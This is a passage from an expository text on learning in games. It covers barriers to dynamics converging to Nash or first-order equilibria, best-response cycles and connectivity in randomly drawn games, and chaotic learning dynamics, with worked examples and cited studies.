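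Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the Lyapunov function is unnecessary. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if some locally tractable rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. Running the rule until it reaches an equilibrium could take exponentially long, so a proof would have to extract an equilibrium from a modest number of steps.

They also use an imaginary contest between Alice and Bob to show why that is difficult. Alice claims to have a convergent rule, and Bob asks for its next step from a limited number of profiles he chooses. Alice answers with very small steps of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which shift probability towards actions with a higher payoff than the player's current average. Bob learns nothing from these steps because he could have calculated them himself. Afterwards, Alice can still describe a rule that agrees with all her answers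 and converges from every start. The rule follows her answers in tiny regions around Bob's profiles and jumps to a fixed equilibrium from everywhere else.

If P and PPAD differ, Alice has a winning strategy, so no proof of the conjecture can work just by querying the rule at polynomially many points, as the proofs for the two families do. This doesn't make the conjecture less plausible, because Alice must know an equilibrium to describe the rule she gives at the end.

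### First-order equilibria on a box

Loops of steady states also occur in games where players choose numbers instead of probabilities over a few actions. When payoffs in these games are not concave, a Nash equilibrium may not exist or may be hard to find, so researchers often look for a first-order Nash equilibrium. At such an equilibrium, no player's payoff has a positive rate of increase in any direction that player can move. If a player chooses a number between 0 and 1, the slope of that player's payoff must be zero inside the interval, zero or negative at 0, and zero or positive at 1.

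Soleymani and colleagues build their main example from a function of three numbers between 0 and 1:

φ(z) = z₁z₂ − z₁z₃ + z₂z₃ − z₂

Its slopes in the three directions are z₂ − z₃, z₁ + z₃ − 1 and z₂ − z₁. On the edge of the cube from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), these are 0, z₁ − 1 and −z₁. The first number is free to vary and has slope zero, while the other two are at 0 and have slopes that are zero or negative, so the whole edge satisfies the first-order conditions. Five more edges do so as well, and the six form a loop:

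(0, 0, 0) – (1, 0, 0) – (1, 1, 0) – (1, 1, 1) – (0, 1, 1) – (0, 0, 1) – (0, 0, 0)

The only other solution is the centre of the cube, where all three slopes are zero.

In the game, Row chooses a point x in the cube, Column chooses a point y, and Column pays Row

φ(x) + ½‖x − y‖²

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between their points. Column can always reduce the payment by moving towards x, so both choose the same point at any first-order equilibrium. The distance term then has slope zero for Row, who needs only to satisfy the conditions for φ. The first-order equilibria are the profiles in which both players choose the same point on the loop or both choose the centre.

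These are weaker than Nash equilibria. If both players choose (1/2, 0, 0), Row receives 0 and cannot gain at a positive rate by starting to move, but Row would receive 1 by jumping to (1/2, 1, 1).

Soleymani and colleagues prove that no continuous deterministic rule can leave all the first-order equilibria fixed and bring every starting point close to them by a common deadline. Their theorem covers any target set with a loop or a higher-dimensional hole, provided that the surrounding space is closed, bounded and can shrink to a point within itself. It also covers rules that change over time, so adjusting the step size doesn't help. They apply the result to gradient methods, including versions that use momentum or extrapolate from recent steps. In gradient methods, players repeatedly move in the direction that raises their payoff fastest.

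Quadratic payoffs are the simplest that can cause this problem in a zero-sum game on a box. If the payoffs are linear, the first-order equilibria form a single corner, edge or face of the box, or the whole box, and none of these has a hole. With quadratic payoffs, the barrier remains after small changes to the game, as long as the target consists of approximate first-order equilibria with a suitable margin of error.

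In this example, however, the failure has a simpler cause. The loop and the centre are separate, and a continuous rule cannot send part of a connected box into one small region and the rest into another, separate region while leaving points in both regions fixed. The same problem arises in any game with two isolated equilibria, including the matching game.

The definition used by Milionis and colleagues avoids this complication because it allows the Lyapunov function to take a different value on each connected piece. By that standard, the game has a convergent rule. Row moves in the direction that raises φ fastest within the cube, and Column moves towards Row's point. The quantity ‖x − y‖² − φ(x) then falls until the players reach a first-order equilibrium. It is 0 on the loop and 1/4 at the centre. The players end at the centre if Row starts on the diagonal from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1), and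 on the loop otherwise. Row ignores the distance term, so this is not ordinary gradient play, but the barrier concerns all continuous rules.

Soleymani and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover rules that aim for one selected equilibrium, keep moving along the set of equilibria, make discontinuous jumps, or use randomness. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, Hart and Mas-Colell's random search with two rounds of recall eventually settles at one of the six pure equilibria with probability 1.

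Adding memory to a deterministic rule does not by itself avoid the theorem. If the memory also takes values in a closed, bounded space without holes, and the target pairs every equilibrium with the same memory state, the target still contains the loop and the theorem still applies. A rule could avoid the theorem by using different memory states to fill in the hole, so that the set of strategy and memory pairs it converges to has no hole even though the strategies in those pairs form a loop.

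## Randomly drawn games: how often best-response adjustment reaches an equilibrium

The Kohlberg–Mertens game depends on exact ties, and researchers designed many other games in this field to make learning fail. To find out how common failure is, one can instead draw a game's payoffs at random, keep them fixed, and check whether players who keep switching to best responses reach a pure equilibrium.

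### Games as graphs

A game's best-response graph has one point for each pure action profile. An arrow runs from one profile to another if a single player can gain by switching to a best response that produces the second profile. The analysis is simplest for generic games, in which players are never indifferent between two of their own actions when the others' actions are fixed. Each player then has at most one arrow out of any profile. A profile with no outgoing arrows is called a sink, and the sinks are the strict pure equilibria.

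If the players move one at a time in random order, they follow the arrows as a Markov chain. The closed classes of this chain are the graph's sink components. A strict equilibrium is a sink component with one profile, and a larger sink component is a trap. Michel Goemans and co-authors introduced the term "sink equilibrium" for both kinds in 2005. Some papers, including *What preferences can* (2026), use a graph with an arrow for every switch that benefits the player making it, not just for best responses.

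A game is acyclic if no path of arrows returns to where it started, as in potential games. A game is weakly acyclic if every profile has a path to a sink. By the absorption criterion, players who move in random order in a finite game are certain to reach an equilibrium from every starting profile exactly when the game is weakly acyclic. A game is connected if it has a sink and every non-sink profile has a path to every sink. Connected games are therefore weakly acyclic, but they can contain cycles.

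### A trap next to the best outcome

This illustrative game, which is not a standard example, adds a third action, D, to the actions A and B of matching pennies. When neither player chooses D, Row earns 1 if their actions match and Column earns 1 if they differ. If both choose D, each earns 2, but if only one does, both earn −1.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
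| Row plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Row plays D | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 |

The only sink is (D, D). The four matching-pennies profiles form a cycle:

(A, A) → (A, B) → (B, B) → (B, A) → (A, A)

At each profile in the cycle, only the player who has just earned 0 wants to switch, and switching to D would earn that player −1. No arrow leaves the cycle, so players who enter it never reach (D, D). They each earn an average of 1/2 per round instead of the 2 they would earn at (D, D).

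When exactly one player uses D, both players want to switch. At (A, D), Row would switch to D and reach the equilibrium, while Column would switch to B and enter the cycle. If a coin toss decides who moves first, the players reach (D, D) with probability 1/2, as they do from the other three profiles with exactly one D. From a uniformly random start, the probability of reaching (D, D) is (1 + 4 × ½)/9 = 1/3.

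*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such probabilities to describe a game's outcome and gives a fast way to calculate them. In its version, players can make any switch that benefits them, with probability proportional to the gain. The result here is still 1/3. At (A, D), Row's switch to D gains 3, and Column's switches to A and B gain 1 and 2, so the players still reach (D, D) half the time.

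### Two players

If each payoff is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, each of a player's actions is equally likely to be the best response to a given action by the opponent. With three actions per player, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible patterns of best responses. Of these, 573 include a pure equilibrium, and only 18 of those also include a cycle, as the example does.

Best-response cycles become common in randomly drawn games as the number of actions grows. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) derive a formula for how often these cycles occur in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*. With 30 actions per player, 64% of games have a pure equilibrium, 84% have a cycle and 48% have both.

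In a two-player game, such a cycle has no exit. Once one player has chosen a best response, only the other can want to move, and that player has only one best response. A generic two-player game with a cycle is therefore never weakly acyclic. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, calculate how often players who start at a random profile nevertheless reach an equilibrium. Combining the two sets of formulas gives the following figures:

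| Actions per player | Games with a pure equilibrium | Share of those that are weakly acyclic | Chance of reaching equilibrium in a game that has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79% | 97% | 98% |
| 10 | 67% | 58% | 72% |
| 30 | 64% | 25% | 46% |
| 100 | 64% | 8% | 27% |

Across all games, including those without a pure equilibrium, the chance of convergence with m actions is close to √(π/m) when m is large. The reason is similar to the birthday problem, in which a small group is surprisingly likely to include two people with the same birthday. Each step leads to an equilibrium with probability about 1/m, but the players start repeating themselves as soon as one of them returns to an earlier action. This typically happens after a number of steps proportional to √m, which is usually too few to find an equilibrium.

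In *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020) let the player who moves choose at random among all actions with a higher payoff than the current one, rather than always the best one. They prove that, as the number of actions grows, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium in games that have one tends to 1 under this rule, whereas it tends to 0 under best responses.

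No improving switch can lead out of a trap under this rule, so such traps are far rarer than best-response cycles. When each player has ten actions, a game has about 0.4 best-response cycles of four profiles on average, because such a cycle requires only four particular best responses. A four-profile trap under this rule also requires the two actions each player uses in the cycle to be that player's two best replies to both of the opponent's. This happens about once in 16,000 games. The game with action D has such a trap, so switching to the less precise rule would not help there.

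Whether best-response adjustment reaches an equilibrium also depends on how the players' payoffs are related. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, show that large zero-sum games have about as many cycles of any given short length as games with independent payoffs, but almost never have a pure equilibrium. With ten actions per player, only about one zero-sum game in 9,200 has one. If the players always receive equal payoffs, there are no cycles, and a game with 30 actions per player has about 15 pure equilibria on average.

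Even a small amount of common interest between players can make convergence likely in large games. Karelas and colleagues cite a result by Hlafo Mimun, Matteo Quattropani and Marco Scarsini for games in which each profile pays both players the same amount with probability p and independent amounts otherwise. For any fixed p above zero, the probability that best responses lead to a pure equilibrium tends to 1 as the number of actions grows. Conflict between players makes convergence less likely. Pangallo and colleagues find that only 2.7% of games with ten actions are acyclic when the correlation between the players' payoffs is −0.7, whereas their formula gives 39% for independent payoffs.

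### More than two players

Adding players makes cycles more common but also creates paths out of them. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) study generic games that have a pure equilibrium and many more players than actions per player. They prove that the share of these games that are not connected is at most e^(−cn), where n is the number of players and c is a positive constant. In their simulations, most games are connected even with few players.

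In a random game with 20 players and two actions each, about ten players want to switch at a typical profile, so most profiles have many arrows in and many arrows out. Johnston and colleagues prove that these ordinary profiles can almost always reach one another. They also show that the unusual profiles are linked to this large group, except for some that few other profiles lead to. An equilibrium is not one of these exceptions, because at least one arrow per player leads into it.

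Acyclic games are extremely rare by comparison. In a random game with ten players and two actions each, fixing the actions of eight players leaves a two-by-two game between the other two, which has a cycle with probability 1/8. Dividing the players into five pairs gives 5 × 2⁸ = 1,280 two-by-two games with independent best responses. The whole game is acyclic only if none of these has a cycle, which happens with probability (7/8)^1280, or about 10^(−74).

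A companion paper, *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026), fixes the number of players and lets the number of actions grow. Among generic games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected tends to about 0.013 for three players and 0.00002 for four. With two players, almost none of these games are even weakly acyclic.

Working backwards from an equilibrium explains these numbers. A line is a set of profiles that differ only in one player's action. In a three-player game, the equilibrium lies on three lines, and every other profile on them has an arrow straight to it. Each of these profiles also lies on two other lines, and is the best response on each with probability 1/k, where k is the number of actions per player. Each line has k − 1 such profiles, so it leads back to about two further lines on average.

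This is a branching process, like a family tree in which everyone has a random number of children with an average of two. The tree that starts from a single line dies out with probability η, where

η = e^(2(η − 1))

which gives η ≈ 0.203. All three trees die out with probability 0.203³, or about 0.008, and then only a few profiles lead to the equilibrium. Games that have a pure equilibrium have 1.58 of them on average, which raises the share of games with such an isolated equilibrium to about 0.013. With four players, each line leads back to three others on average, so the trees rarely die out. With two players the average is only one, and a tree of that kind is certain to die out eventually.

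### What this implies for a simple learning rule

Under best response with inertia, each player independently chooses a best response to the previous round with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats their last action. Peyton Young proved that this rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game. From any profile in such a game, a path of switches by one player at a time leads to a sink. At each step, there is a positive probability that only the next player on the path switches, so the absorption criterion applies.

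The rule is uncoupled and uses only the latest round, so by Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem it must fail in some games. Johnston and colleagues show that, among generic games with a pure equilibrium, the share in which it fails goes to zero as the number of players grows, however many actions each player has. For a fixed number of players above two, convergence is certain in all but a small share of games with many actions. For three players, this share is at most about 1.3%, because convergence requires only weak acyclicity. The actual share is closer to 0.5%, since many games with an isolated equilibrium also have another that is easy to reach. With two players and many actions, almost every game has starting points from which the rule never reaches equilibrium.

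Connectedness also matters when players make rare mistakes. In a connected game, one mistake is enough to move the players between any two equilibria, because best responses can lead from the resulting profile to any other equilibrium. Counting mistakes therefore cannot favour one equilibrium over another if all mistakes are equally likely, and selection depends on some mistakes being more probable than others.

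### Fixed and random order

Inertia and random order help because they let players leave a cycle at different points. Heinrich and colleagues compare random order with a fixed rotation in which player 1 moves first, then player 2, and so on. In one of their examples, with three players and two actions each, players moving in rotation can repeat the same four profiles forever, because the player who could leave the cycle never gets a turn at the right moment. When the order is random, the players eventually reach the equilibrium.

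The difference is extreme in large games. Let q be the number of combinations of actions open to everyone except the player with the most actions. Heinrich and colleagues prove that, with n players, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium in a fixed order is at most

6n √(log q) / √q

With 30 players and two actions each, q is 2²⁹ and the bound is about 3.5%. The bound tends to zero as the number of players grows. If the players move in random order, the probability of reaching an equilibrium tends to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which is also the share of large games that have a pure equilibrium. Researchers had already proved this for two actions per player, and simulations by Heinrich and colleagues show the same pattern with more actions when there are at least three players. *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) extends the two-action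 result to games with ties. With two players, the order does not affect the probability, because a player called twice in a row keeps the same action the second time.

Among the simulated three-player games that reached equilibrium, those with a more random order of moves took longer on average.

### Cycles and chaos under other learning rules

Best-response cycles also help to predict whether more realistic learners converge. Pangallo and colleagues drew 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and simulated six learning rules, including fictitious play and reinforcement learning, from 100 starting points in each game. For every game they calculated

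(actions on cycles) / (actions on cycles + pure equilibria)

counting the actions of one player. In the game with action D, this is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3, exactly the probability that best responses fail from a random start. Across the simulated games, grouped by their cycles and equilibria, the ratio explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge.

The ratio is less reliable for individual games. Learners still failed to converge in some games without cycles. Fictitious play converged more often than predicted because it can approach mixed equilibria. When learners did not converge, their paths usually did not follow the best-response cycle closely.

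Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, had already found that such paths are often chaotic. In their simulations of two-player games with 50 actions each, players give each action a score and choose it with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the score. They update it by

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy

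If α is zero, the players remember everything and the rule is the exponential weights algorithm. A larger α makes them forget faster. With short memories and strongly conflicting payoffs, the players' strategies settled at a fixed point. With long memories and payoffs that were uncorrelated or moderately opposed, the strategies typically moved chaotically. In one run, the probability of playing an action rose in bursts, and fell as low as 10^(−72) during the long periods between them.

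Under this rule, play can settle down without reaching an equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues found that in games with two actions, players who forget quickly or respond weakly to payoffs can settle near an equal mixture of their actions, far from any Nash equilibrium. Galla and Farmer note that parameters estimated from experiments fall near or inside the chaotic region, but most of those experiments used games with few actions.

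Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, study the same rule with more players. The range of parameters for which learning always leads to a single fixed point shrinks towards zero as players are added. This is compatible with the finding that almost all games with many players and a pure equilibrium are connected, because connectedness means only that a path to equilibrium exists. Players who move at random will eventually follow such a path. The players in these simulations all adjust at once by a deterministic formula, so, like players who move in a fixed order, they can fail to follow one.

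### Why these frequencies may not apply to real games

The favourable results exclude games without a pure equilibrium, where best responses can never settle. Such games make up about 37% of large random games with independent payoffs. The results also show only that players eventually reach an equilibrium, not how soon. Johnston and colleagues expect the time that best response with inertia takes to grow exponentially with the number of players, so guaranteed convergence may have little practical value in a large game.

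Real games also differ from random draws. A uniform draw almost never produces a potential game, although potential games are a natural model of congested roads. Sequential games often have ties when written as a single payoff table, and little is known about the connectivity of games with ties and more than two actions per player.

The stag hunt among 20 hunters is a familiar game, but it is unlike most randomly drawn games. Almost all random games of that size with a pure equilibrium are connected, so one mistake can lead from any equilibrium to any other. In the stag hunt, it takes five mistakes for the hunters to abandon stag. The hunters' payoffs depend only on how many others choose each action, and independently drawn payoffs would almost never have this regularity.

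Pangallo and colleagues compare their approach to Robert May's work in ecology. May showed that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable, although many real ecosystems have lasted a long time. This led ecologists to look for the features that distinguish real ecosystems from random ones. It is not yet clear whether real games differ from random ones in a similar way, because researchers do not know how often play in complicated real games settles down.
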